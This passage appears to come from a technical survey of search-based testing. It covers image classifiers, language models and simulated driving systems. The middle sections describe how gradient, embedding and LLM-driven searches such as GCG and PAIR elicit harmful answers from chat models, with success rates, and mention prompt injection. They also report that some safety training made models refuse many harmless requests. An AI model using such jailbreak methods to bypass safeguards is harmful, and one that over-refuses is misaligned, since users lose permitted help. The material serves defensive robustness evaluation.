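Newer methods have reduced drift. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) attach a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjust the network's weights until the picture makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The search moves through these weights instead of the latent noise. A second term in the loss keeps the new picture close to the original.

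HyNeA and an older diffusion method, GIFTbench, caused a wrong answer in every test on three ImageNet classifiers. Mimicry, which uses a generative adversarial network, did so in 82% to 95% of tests. People judging the pictures found the original object in 78.7% of cases for HyNeA, 46.3% for GIFTbench and 28.7% for Mimicry, so even with HyNeA, about one in five reported failures may be false.

These percentages come from 20 raters whose agreement was only fair. GIFTbench could produce only two of the ten classes, so its percentage is based on four pictures. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is more reliable because it is based on 20 pictures for each method.

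A simpler remedy is to keep latent points near the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied *truncation*, which replaces a latent point w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average point and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0.6, every point moves 40% of the way to the average. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 test pictures without truncation and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6. The measured variety of the accepted pictures fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Truncation thus gives the tester more valid tests from a smaller reachable set, and a failure that occurs only on unusual pictures may no longer be in it.

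All 25 pictures in each group had already passed an automatic check of the classifier's confidence and the picture's similarity to the original. People still rejected 14 in the first group and 5 in the second.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tries to control drift by pairing each starting picture with examples of other classes and moving towards them in a set direction. It treats a changed answer as a reason to investigate, not a definite error, which is a sensible way to read the results of any search in a latent space.

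### Checks on a learned space

The vehicle company does not need a learned space for its 60 combinations, because it can test them all. It might want one if it had thousands of car models or backgrounds with no natural order. Before it counts a point found in such a space as a failure, it should do three things:

1. Decode the point. A generator can do this directly. With a space like RoboMD's, someone must describe the nearest condition that can exist and build it in the simulator.
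2. Execute the test. Run the real detector on the decoded picture, after saving and reloading it, and record what happens. A prediction from a nearby example only says which test to run next. The same holds for predictions from a learned simulator, and *DreamTest* (2026) accordingly sets aside a budget for validating them in the real one.
3. Have a person confirm it. Show the picture without its label and ask what it contains. The question "Is there a car in this picture?" suggests the answer.

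These checks catch false failures, but they do not find real failures that the space hides. The company can test whether the space's predictions extend to new conditions by removing every snow picture from the labelled set, rebuilding the space and checking how well it predicts the results in snow. Removing a few pictures at random would be a much easier test, because similar snow pictures would remain.

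The company should also test the detector on a random sample of the conditions the method predicts are safe. If the detector passes on all of a sample of 59, the failure rate among the conditions predicted safe is probably below 5%. If it fails on several, the company should stop using the predictions to decide what to skip.

People also need to check only a sample of the reported failures. Suppose a search reports 300 failures and people confirm 20 of a random 50. The company can then estimate that about 120 of the 300 are real, with a plausible range of roughly 80 to 160, and should report that estimate instead of 300.

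## Testing language models with text and with embeddings

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT-tiny, a small model that classifies text, has 30,522 tokens. These can form 932 million sequences of two tokens and about 5 × 10^89 sequences of twenty. A covering array would still be too large, because covering every pair of tokens in just two positions takes 932 million tests.

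Tokens have no natural order, so text can't be changed in small steps. The model converts each token into an embedding, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance between BERT-tiny's embeddings as the largest difference in any one number. The closest two tokens were 0.030 apart, and the median token was 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. The paper studied embedding changes as small as 0.001. The smallest possible token swap is 30 times that size, and swapping the median token for its nearest neighbour is about 100 times that size. Even adding one token, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A search on text therefore can't make a slight change and see whether the score improves, as a search on an image can by changing a pixel by one grey level.

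Text is also hard to search in a formal sense. *MEMSAD* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to search over tokens for the best text that a retrieval system will fetch and a detector will not flag. If the embeddings can take any value, the problem can be solved in polynomial time as long as the same units of the network stay switched on. But a real network has an enormous number of these on-off patterns, so the continuous problem is not easy either. Testers usually need only one failing text, and finding one may be much easier than finding the best.

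A tester can shrink the space by searching over templates, with short lists of options for the topic, tone and language of a request. The tester can then use the methods for ordinary lists, but the search will miss any failure that depends on wording outside the templates.

### Searching for failing text

The graded score in a text search is often the probability that the model gives a particular response it should not give. Some services return only text, so another model has to grade the responses.

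Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) describe three strategies in *TROPT*, a toolkit for text search. Gradient-guided methods use the slope at each token's embedding to estimate how every possible replacement would change the score. The estimate is rough because a swap is a large step, so these methods typically use it to shortlist candidates and then run the model on them. Continuous-relaxation methods search the embeddings and convert the result to tokens during or after the search. Query-only methods, such as random search and genetic algorithms, need only the score.

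A search without gradients can be very effective on small classifiers. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) applied such a search to text, graphs and DNA. It tried every permitted one-symbol change, kept the best results and repeated the process. In DNA, several three-letter codes stand for the same building block of a protein, so some letters can change without changing the protein. Replacing about a tenth of the letters in this way cut one gene classifier's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. On restaurant and shop reviews, the search cut the accuracy of a classifier of the same type to 33.2%, compared with 94.5% under random word replacements.

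Kuleshov and colleagues attribute these failures to chance. In a large vocabulary, many tokens happen to appear mostly with one label in the training data, and the classifier learns to rely on them. This explanation fits text better than DNA, which has only 64 three-letter codes and far fewer opportunities for chance patterns.

### A search that missed failures known to exist

In 2023, a model could easily seem safe because the text searches used to test it were weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make three models produce toxic words. GPT-2 had no chat or safety training, LLaMA had only chat training, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA trained against toxic replies. Each method could choose up to 30 tokens. When those tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded in 84%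 of cases on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded in 16%, 10% and 1%.

Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were too weak to break it. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had solutions. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 generated next. After "Barack" it nearly always generated "Obama", but a few sequences led to something else. They chose a rare continuation, with a probability of one in a million, as the target. Both methods then had to find a sequence that produced it. The table shows how often they succeeded, including when they could use more tokens than the known solution.

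| Tokens the search could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, so the comparison does not show that it needs less compute than the two searches. If one random opening in a million works, about 118,000 random tries would match ARCA's 11.1%. The results do show that both searches usually miss solutions that exist. The test used harmless target words, and it used GPT-2 because brute force on larger models took too much compute. It therefore showed that the low success rates on Vicuna were poor evidence that Vicuna was safe, but not whether it was safe.

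Searching over images gave a much clearer result than searching over text. A multimodal model turns an image into embeddings and passes them to its language model, so a tester can follow the gradient back to the pixels. Carlini and colleagues did this on versions of three such models, and small changes to random starting images produced the chosen toxic output every time. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, uses Vicuna without retraining it, so the search over continuous image inputs always succeeded on the same language model where nearly every text search had failed.

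They conjectured that a better text search would succeed too. The picture result alone could not prove this, because a picture's embeddings may not match any text. But later in 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, a gradient-guided search that, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif, subtly modified an earlier algorithm. *MixAT* (2025), which compares ways of training models to resist such searches, includes GCG results on four models without that training. Under GCG, Zephyr-7B gave harmful answers to 85% of requests, Llama3-8B to 47.5%, and the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to 70% each.

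Text searches are still improving. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods on an equal computing budget and found that some little-used ones did better than the defaults. A tester who runs only a default method may therefore overrate a model.

The search budget matters as much as the method. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) allowed up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates, or 131,072 candidates per text, and report that models look more robust than they are when the budget is smaller. They tested models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Failure is unusually clear for these models, which fail when they score an irrelevant or rejected text above a relevant or preferred one.

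A text search that finds nothing is therefore informative only if the same search, with the same budget, can find known failures. The tester can check this by running the search on problems with known solutions, as Carlini and colleagues did, or on an older version of the model with a known weakness.

### Searching the embeddings directly

If a model's weights are open, the tester can ignore the vocabulary and vary the embeddings. Let E(x) be the embeddings of a prompt x, and y a response the model should not give. The search looks for the change δ that maximises

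log p(y | E(x) + δ), with the change to each token no longer than ε

This is the projected gradient search that works well on pixels. It works in both cases because there are many numbers to vary. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt has 81,920.

A search over embeddings usually finds a set of embeddings that doesn't match any text a person could type. Whether this result counts as a failure depends on how people will use the system. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can feed it embeddings directly, and in a multimodal model, an image can produce some of them. If a service accepts only text, an embedding that causes a failure is a reason to look for text that also causes one.

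### The projection gap

The obvious way to turn embeddings into text is projection, which replaces each embedding with the nearest token. The resulting text reproduces the failure only if the failure region around the embedding includes that token. For example, if the model fails only within 0.2 of the embedding and the nearest token is 0.6 away, the projected text won't trigger the failure.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, using an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. With one optimised embedding added to the input, the model kept writing until it reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 mathematics problems, compared with 2% of them normally. When they replaced the embedding with the nearest token, the effect vanished and the score returned to roughly its value before the search.

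They tried several remedies. One was to add random noise during the search, which should favour embeddings that work over a wider region. The search still succeeded with noise ten times the typical spread of the model's token embeddings, but projection still destroyed the effect. Projecting repeatedly during the search did not help, and neither did other ways of measuring which token is nearest.

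This shows that the nearest token does not cause the failure, but other text still might. For a single position, a tester could mostly settle this by trying every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 models. With several positions there are too many combinations to try, so the tester needs a separate text search.

A change to an embedding can also be too small to change the nearest token. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, made small worst-case changes to the input embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks, from detecting emotions to writing headlines. When they mapped each changed embedding back to the most similar token, they got the original token every time. Yet in their robustness tests, gradient-based changes to the embeddings lowered one model's average score from 53.2 to 32.3. A drop this large can therefore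 occur without any change in the nearest text.

A proof that no embedding change of up to 0.001 makes BERT-tiny fail does not cover any word swap, because the nearest other token is at least 0.030 away. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore presents its results as applying to continuous changes, not replaced words.

For each set of replaced words, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, looked for the smallest embedding change that shifted a BERT classifier's output by about the same amount. The number of replaced words predicted the size of that embedding change only moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.68. In one news story, five chosen replacements changed the classifier's answer from science and technology to business, while five random ones left it unchanged.

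A neural network that read the original words and their replacements predicted the size much better, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.95. But when Li and colleagues trained it on random replacements in news stories and tested it on film reviews, the correlation was 0.64, about the same as for counting words. Such a predictor needs training data from the kind of text it will score. Even then, it only estimates the damage from a replacement, and does not turn a failing embedding into a sentence.

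### Can a cheap test predict an expensive one?

An embedding search might still be useful if models that do badly on it also do badly on text searches. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 open models and 300 harmful requests in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. Six text searches produced a total of 727 candidate prompts for each request. A model failed on a request if any candidate drew an answer that two classifiers both classified as harmful. This took more than seven million attempts in all.

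The paper compared the results with three tests that used little compute. The first searched the embeddings. The second, called prefilling, supplied the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. The third sent the request unchanged. The right-hand column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the approximate total time on one H100 graphics processor.

| Test | Seconds per request | Hours for 33 models and 300 requests |
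|---|---|---|
| Six text searches | 1,731 | 4,760 |
| Embedding search | 5 | 14 |
| Prefilling | 1 | 3 |
| Plain request | 1 | 3 |

Of the three tests, the plain request came closest to ranking models as the text searches did. Across model families, its rank correlation with the text searches was 0.94, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the other two. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.83, 0.73 and 0.61 respectively. A τ of 0.83 means that, ignoring ties, the plain request and the text searches put about 92% of pairs of models in the same order.

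This is surprising, because plain requests rarely succeed. Fewer than 5% of them got a harmful answer, except on very weak models. These small percentages predict poorly how often the text searches will succeed, and embedding search and prefilling both predicted this better. Beyer and colleagues report that the low-compute tests can achieve a linear correlation of 0.87. They conclude that prefilling was generally the weakest of the three.

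The advantage of plain requests also depends on how many there are. They ranked the models better than embedding search did when there were at least 50 of them, and worse when there were fewer. This is because too many models give no harmful answers in a small sample. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, it has an 82% chance of giving none in a random sample of 10, a 36% chance in a sample of 50, and a 0.2% chance in a sample of 300. Two fairly robust models will often tie at zero harmful answers after 10 requests, even if one is much safer than the other.

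As models improve, testers need more requests to find a failure, as Beyer and colleagues expect. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a tester who sent 300 requests would see no failure 74% of the time, and would need to send about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

They also checked whether the low-compute tests could track changes in a model during safety training. They trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a method that teaches a model to interrupt harmful answers, and measured it at several points between 1 and 300 steps. The results of all three tests broadly tracked those of the text searches, and plain requests again gave the best ranking. A developer could use these tests to choose which versions to search fully.

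Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Beyer and colleagues say that larger models and other searches need further tests. Many of the 33 models were variants of the same few base models, so they are not 33 independent cases. Even a good ranking does not measure how often the best model will fail.

The *MixAT* results allow a small check of whether plain requests predict the success of attacks across differently trained versions of the same model. *MixAT* tested ten versions of Zephyr-7B with 40 plain requests and six kinds of text attack. The rank correlation between results for the plain requests and the combined attacks, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.79, which is fairly high for so few requests. But the plain requests did not distinguish between two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Neither version gave a harmful answer to any of the 40, but at least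 one attack succeeded on 82.5% of the requests for one version and 7.5% for the other.

The version that failed on 82.5% was trained to resist embedding changes. An embedding search might therefore overrate it too, since the search would repeat the kind of test used in training.

### Does training on embeddings protect against text?

In *adversarial training*, a search produces difficult inputs while the model trains, and the model learns to answer them properly. Running a text search at every step takes a lot of compute, so several methods search the embeddings instead. *MixAT* proposes applying embedding changes on top of paraphrased requests, and compares this with using either one alone. The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

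| Model | No extra training | Embedding changes only | Paraphrases only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

The gap between the last column and the others is far too large to result from testing only 40 requests, but smaller differences may result from it, since each request counts for 2.5 points. The text of the paper gives 12.5% for Zephyr instead of 15%, a difference of one request.

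Training on embeddings alone protected against some text searches. GCG, which adds a string of optimised tokens to a request, succeeded on 5% to 12.5% of requests after this training. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, still succeeded on 55% to 72.5%. The difference makes sense if the embedding changes stay near the original request, because a rewritten request can be far from it. Applying the changes to paraphrases moves the training farther from the original request.

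Training Zephyr-7B with the combined method cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for the embedding-only method and $192 for an earlier method that trained on GCG inputs. However, the combined training made models less useful. Llama3-8B answered 98% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous before the training and 40% after it, and Qwen2.5-32B fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. Some of the gain in safety therefore probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds. But the embedding-only versions refused about as often, so refusals do not explain why the combined method did so much better than the embedding-only one.

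Other studies find weaker protection. Kuleshov and colleagues retrained their gene classifier with embedding changes, which raised its accuracy under their search from 8.9% to only 33.9%. Tamber and colleagues tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Gradient-guided token swaps fooled the ordinary reward model in 95.3% of cases, compared with 92.7% after training on embedding changes and 68.3% after training on token swaps. Embedding training slowed the search from an average of 94 edits to 123, but training on swaps slowed it more, to 258.

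Training on embedding changes or token swaps gave little protection against inserted text. In a model that reorders search results, adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the passage's score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 20.1% after training on embedding changes and 21.8% after training on token swaps. Training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.2%. A mixture of all these methods gave the broadest protection.

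*SecPO* (2026) reports that embedding changes did not help train Llama 3.1 8B to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model is processing. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of text examples. The researchers tried six ways of adding embedding changes, and attacks succeeded more often with each one (2.2% to 7.0%), so they used text searches in the rest of their experiments.

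Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a theoretical reason for protection from embedding training to carry over to ordinary inputs. For linear transformers, which are simplified language models, trained on regression problems, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. The proof does not cover real language models, and reducing the bound does not guarantee a smaller error. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related finding from 2025, that training on adversarial endings of one length can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. This finding also concerns only strings added to a prompt, not rewritten requests.

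### Language models that write the tests

PAIR uses one language model to search for failures in another. The first model writes a prompt, receives the answer and a grade, and revises the prompt. TAP does the same but follows several lines of revision at once. Both need only black-box access.

On all four *MixAT* models without extra training, PAIR succeeded more often than GCG:

| Model | GCG | TAP | PAIR | Templates written by people |
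|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 47.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 75% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The methods may have had different budgets, so the table does not rank them by efficiency. It shows that a list of existing templates is worth running before any search. However, none of the four models is a current frontier model, and developers have had time to train newer models against well-known templates.

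The two kinds of search also reach different inputs. A token search can in principle produce any sequence, but what it finds is often gibberish. A language model writes readable prompts that are closer to what users type, and an engineer can usually see what they have in common. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that a search using a language model is limited to what that model would write. If the model refuses to write about a subject, or always uses the same few approaches, the search will miss some inputs however long it runs. Using several different writing models or keeping an archive of varied prompts, as in quality-diversity search, reduces this problem.

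Rewriting can also change what the prompt asks for, which is the text version of label drift in images. If a harmful request gradually turns into a harmless one, the tested model is right to answer it, but a careless grader may count the answer as a failure. The grader therefore needs to see the original request as well as the answer.

A newer approach is to train a model to find failures. Ben-Tov and Sharif call these investigator models, and most learn through reinforcement learning. A trained investigator can write tests for many requests without starting a new search each time, but training it takes a lot of computing power. This makes more sense for a team that tests every new version of a model than for one that needs a single evaluation. Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to invent new token-search algorithms, so a model that passes today's searches should be tested again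 when newer ones appear.

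## Combining the searches in one evaluation and reading the result

In a full evaluation, the tester runs several of these searches in turn. The sweep of the lists comes first because a few tests of each combination show where a continuous search is worth running. Later stages reduce the failures to a few confirmed weaknesses. Guided searches cannot measure how often the system fails, so the evaluation also needs an audit, which is a separate random sample of tests.

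| Stage | What it passes on | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sweep of the lists | The lowest score in each combination, with its setting | The samples miss a narrow failure, so that combination gets no further search |
| 2. Continuous search in the worst combinations | Every failing setting, with the saved test, random seed and software version | Several combinations share one weakness, and the search spends its budget on it |
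| 3. Replay on the real system | The failures that recur, and how often | Testers replay only failures, so they never find false passes |
| 4. Grouping | One group of failures per apparent weakness | One weakness counts as several, or two count as one |
| 5. Description | The values at which the system fails | The description is wider or narrower than the real failure region |
| 6. Regression set | Tests to rerun on every new version | The new version passes those tests but fails on similar ones |
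| 7. Random audit | The number of failures in a random sample | Engineers use the audit to guide repairs, then count it as independent evidence |

The audit comes last in the table, and the company should run it last, but it should draw the audit's settings before the sweep so that the search results can't influence them.

### Dividing 2,000 pictures

For the invented vehicle detector, the company could divide its budget like this:

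- 600 pictures for the sweep, with 10 random settings of angle, brightness and distance in each of the 60 combinations.
- 1,200 pictures for the continuous search, with 150 in each of the 8 combinations that scored lowest. That is enough for 21 rounds of CMA-ES.
- 200 pictures for the audit, drawn at random from all combinations and ranges.

Replays and follow-up tests need a small extra budget. This plan is simpler than narrowing the search in several rounds, but 52 combinations each get only 10 sweep pictures and about three audit pictures.

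Suppose the sweep finds three failures, all of orange cars in snow. The eight worst combinations include orange cars in snow on all three backgrounds, so 450 of the 1,200 search pictures go to what may be a single weakness. The company could instead have searched only the worst of those three and used the other two places for different kinds of scene. The search finds 180 more failures, and the audit finds none. The table shows what happens to the 183 failures.

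| Group | Failures | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Orange cars in snow, at 140 to 170 degrees and more than 50 metres away | 130 | The detector also misses a real orange car in snow |
| White cars in fog, more than 85 metres away | 41 | Two people cannot find the car either, so these do not count |
| Black cars in rain on a dim motorway | 12 | The detector finds the car in real photographs |

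The 183 failures therefore amount to one confirmed weakness. The company should keep the third group on file, because a few real photographs can't prove that the simulator was wrong.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the detector fails on a share p of the settings that the audit could draw. One random picture passes with probability 1 − p, so 200 independent pictures all pass with probability (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

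p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The bound is therefore about 1.5%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A higher failure rate would make a clean audit even less likely. If one of the 200 pictures had failed, the bound would be 2.35%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the audit sampled, in which every combination, and every value in each range, had the same chance of being drawn. The orange weakness covers a sixth of the angles, 53% of the distances and 3 of the 60 combinations, which is 0.44% of the audit's settings. On a winter route where it always snows, it would cover 1.75%, which is above the bound even though the audit was clean. If the company knows how common each kind of weather, colour and background is where the detector will work, it should draw the audit's settings at those frequencies.

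A clean audit is also weak evidence about any one combination. If the detector failed on 89% of the settings in a single combination and nowhere else, its overall failure rate would still be just under 1.5%. The audit had a 41% chance of missing the orange weakness, so its clean result is no reason to dismiss the failures the search found.

For very rare failures, 200 tests are far too few. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle on a road with a slippery patch. Random testing took 30,298 runs on average to find a failure. A tester would need about 91,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 30,298.

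If engineers change the detector because of an audit failure, they need a new random sample to judge the repair. Rerunning the old one shows only whether they fixed the cases they already knew about.

### Why a guided search gives no failure rate

The detector failed on 180 of the 1,200 pictures from the continuous search, or 15%. This percentage depends on which combinations the company chose and how close the optimiser stayed to the failures it found. A better optimiser would have produced a higher percentage on the same detector.

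The parking experiments in *DreamTest* show this effect with real data. A trained agent had to park a simulated car, and each search could submit 50 tests. Random testing found 0.5 failures on average, while two searches that used the same learned predictor found 6.6 and 14.5 new failures. The agent was the same each time, but the failure rates were 1%, 13% and 29%.

A drop in failures from one version to the next is also hard to interpret. If the search finds 180 failures before a repair and 90 after it, the failure region may have shrunk by half, or the optimiser may have converged on a different region. The company should compare versions on the same random tests.

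### Replay on the real system

For the vehicle detector, the real system is the version the company will release, running on pictures from its own camera. The company first runs that version on every saved failure, which takes little computing time. Setting up real cars takes much longer, so the company sorts the failures into rough groups and recreates a few from each.

Sorokin and colleagues measured how often a simple driving simulator and a realistic one produced the same pass-or-fail result. The results matched in 62% of scenarios for one driving system and 79% for the other, but almost all of these matches were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both simulators. A failure in the simple simulator was therefore weak evidence unless it also occurred in the realistic one.

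The simple simulator also missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed there in the realistic simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the motorway tests failed. Replaying only failures can't reveal this, so testers should also replay some tests that passed.

The same test can also give different results in the same simulator. Software testers call such a test *flaky*. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati reran random tests in five driving setups. Depending on the setup and the requirement, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. In one scene, the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second. Random search found between 12 and 888 more failures when it ran each test several times and kept the worst result.

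*Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in the CARLA simulator and 0% in MetaDrive. Testers therefore have to measure flakiness in the simulator they use.

The variation can also come from the system under test. One of the systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) is lift-dispatching software that uses a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but the software can make different decisions when the same test is repeated. If those decisions sometimes cause long waits, real passengers will experience them too, so the tester shouldn't dismiss the failure as a simulator problem.

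A test that fails on 30% of its runs has a 70% chance of passing a single replay and a 17% chance of passing five in a row. Testers should therefore replay each selected failure several times and report how many replays failed, such as two in five. Throwing out every unstable test would remove many cases near the boundary between passing and failing, where a small variation can decide the outcome.

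*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* runs each test in more than one simulator and favours failures on which the simulators agree, because these are less likely to be artefacts of one simulator. But this rule would have discarded most of the failures found in Sorokin and colleagues' realistic simulator, because their simple simulator did not reproduce them.

### Grouping failures that have the same cause

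In a guided search, one weakness can produce hundreds of failures. For driving tests, Sorokin and colleagues described each failed run by measurements such as the smallest distance to another road user, the car's speed at that moment and the hardest braking, then grouped similar runs with a clustering algorithm.

Grouping the failures by kind changed which search looked better. In the emergency-braking test, a surrogate-assisted search found an average of 164 failures per run, compared with 76 for a search that used only the realistic simulator. But the surrogate-assisted search covered 11% of the failure groups, while the other search covered 60%.

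*DreamTest* provides a second example, with a simulated toy car. When a genetic algorithm started from failures recorded during the car's training, 36.8 of its 50 tests failed on average. Of these, 33.0 exactly repeated recorded failures, and the 3.8 new ones covered only 1.1 groups. Another method scored a pool of random roads with the same predictor, ran the 50 that scored as most dangerous, and found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups.

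The paper counts a failure as new if, after rounding to four decimal places, it differs from every recorded failure in at least one setting. A road with one slightly different bend could count as new, so the count of groups is also needed.

The number of groups depends on the clustering method. *DreamTest* reports results for every number of clusters from 2 to 40, so that the comparison does not depend on one convenient choice. An engineer still has to look at examples from each group, because two faults can make a car leave the road in the same way, and one fault can make it leave in different ways.

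The vehicle detector processes single pictures, so there are no runs to compare. The company can instead group failures that share the same weather, colour and background and are close in angle, brightness and distance. It should then check whether neighbouring groups belong together, as those for orange cars in snow did across the three backgrounds.

### Describing each failure region

To show an engineer which conditions matter, the company can start from a failing setting for the orange cars and change one thing at a time. Colour matters if a white car passes the test in the same snowy scene, and snow matters too if the orange car passes in clear weather. The company then tests about 20 new settings inside the described region and 20 just outside it, because the search may have stopped short of the true edges.

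Jodat and colleagues produced such descriptions automatically. One of their systems divides an internet connection among eight classes of traffic so that video calls don't freeze. Using their method, they found that call quality fails when the combined traffic in three classes exceeds 75% of the classes' combined maximum. This limit was useful even though the failures did not show a fault, since no equipment could keep up with unlimited traffic. A network expert with more than 25 years' experience said he could not have worked out the limit from his own knowledge and existing tests.

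According to the aircraft's handbook, 47 of the 56 rules for their autopilot also described conditions in which no autopilot could have succeeded. The other nine could be real faults or could involve conditions that the handbook doesn't mention. If the testers had only counted failures, they would not have known how many were unavoidable.

### Keeping a regression set

A regression set contains tests that the company reruns on every new version. If it contains only old failures, it will usually exaggerate the improvement. *DreamTest* shows why with an agent that keeps a simulated humanoid upright. The researchers took 10,658 starting positions from the agent's training records and ran them again with the final agent. More than half of the recorded failures now passed, but 406 recorded passes now failed, so the overall failure rate fell only from 7.0% to 6.6%.

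Some results changed because the agent had learned more, and others may have changed by chance. Either way, retesting only the old failures would have made it look as if the agent had overcome most of its weaknesses. The regression set should therefore also include cases the agent passed, especially those just outside each failure region.

The company should keep the regression pictures out of the training data, because retraining on failures can be too narrow a fix. It should also draw some new settings from each described region every time, and record the version, random seed and result so that engineers can later tell which version failed.

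### Surrogates for slow tests

A surrogate like the one Arif and colleagues trained is most useful when each test takes minutes. The vehicle detector runs too quickly to need one.

The surrogates of Jodat and colleagues predict a test's graded score. The method first runs a set of tests and trains seven kinds of model on the results. It then uses the most accurate of the seven to decide whether each new random test needs to run:

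1. Predict the score, where zero or more is a pass.
2. Add and subtract the model's average error.
3. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, accept the prediction without running the test.
4. Otherwise, run the test and retrain the models on the result.

Suppose the average error is 2. A predicted score of 8 gives an interval from 6 to 10, so the method records a pass. A prediction of −1 gives an interval from −3 to 1, so the method runs the test. Individual errors can be larger than the average, so some accepted predictions will be wrong. In experiments on 12 requirements with fast simulations, an average of about 1.4% of the recorded results were wrong.

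A rule learner then uses the real and predicted results to build a *failure model*, the set of if-then rules whose average accuracy was 83%. Across 16 requirements, these rules caught 88% of the failures, and 72% of the tests they labelled as failures did fail. Rules learned from random testing without a surrogate caught 83% of the failures, and 57% of the tests they labelled as failures did fail.

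These percentages come from tests within the same input ranges as the training data. They don't show how well the rules would predict results at higher speeds or in other weather. Even within those ranges, 28% of the tests labelled as failures passed.

Sorokin and colleagues used a surrogate method based on this one as a baseline. In a test where another car cuts in ahead, the baseline considered 825 scenarios per run on average and found 88 failures. A search using the realistic simulator alone considered only 320 scenarios but found 129 failures. Considering more scenarios does not help if the surrogate wrongly rejects the ones that would fail.

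*DreamTest* predicts how a test will unfold as well as its result. It uses the step-by-step records that engineers already have from training an agent by trial and error. A neural network learns from these records to predict the next observation, the agent's next action, whether the episode ends and whether it ends in failure. Given a new starting situation, the network predicts several whole episodes without running the simulator.

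Each predicted episode gets a failure score that weights the failure prediction at each step by the chance that the episode ends there. Suppose an episode has a 30% chance of ending at step 10, with a failure prediction of 0.9, and a 70% chance of ending at step 40, with a failure prediction of 0.1. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The method averages the scores of several predicted episodes.

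The table shows the average number of new failures found in 50 simulator runs with the best search method for each surrogate. Both columns use groups of ten trained models.

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Keeping a toy car on the road | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Predicting whole episodes helped most on the toy car, where failure depends on how the car handles the bends ahead. On the humanoid task, where the starting posture largely determines whether the humanoid falls, it made little difference, and that difference could be due to chance.

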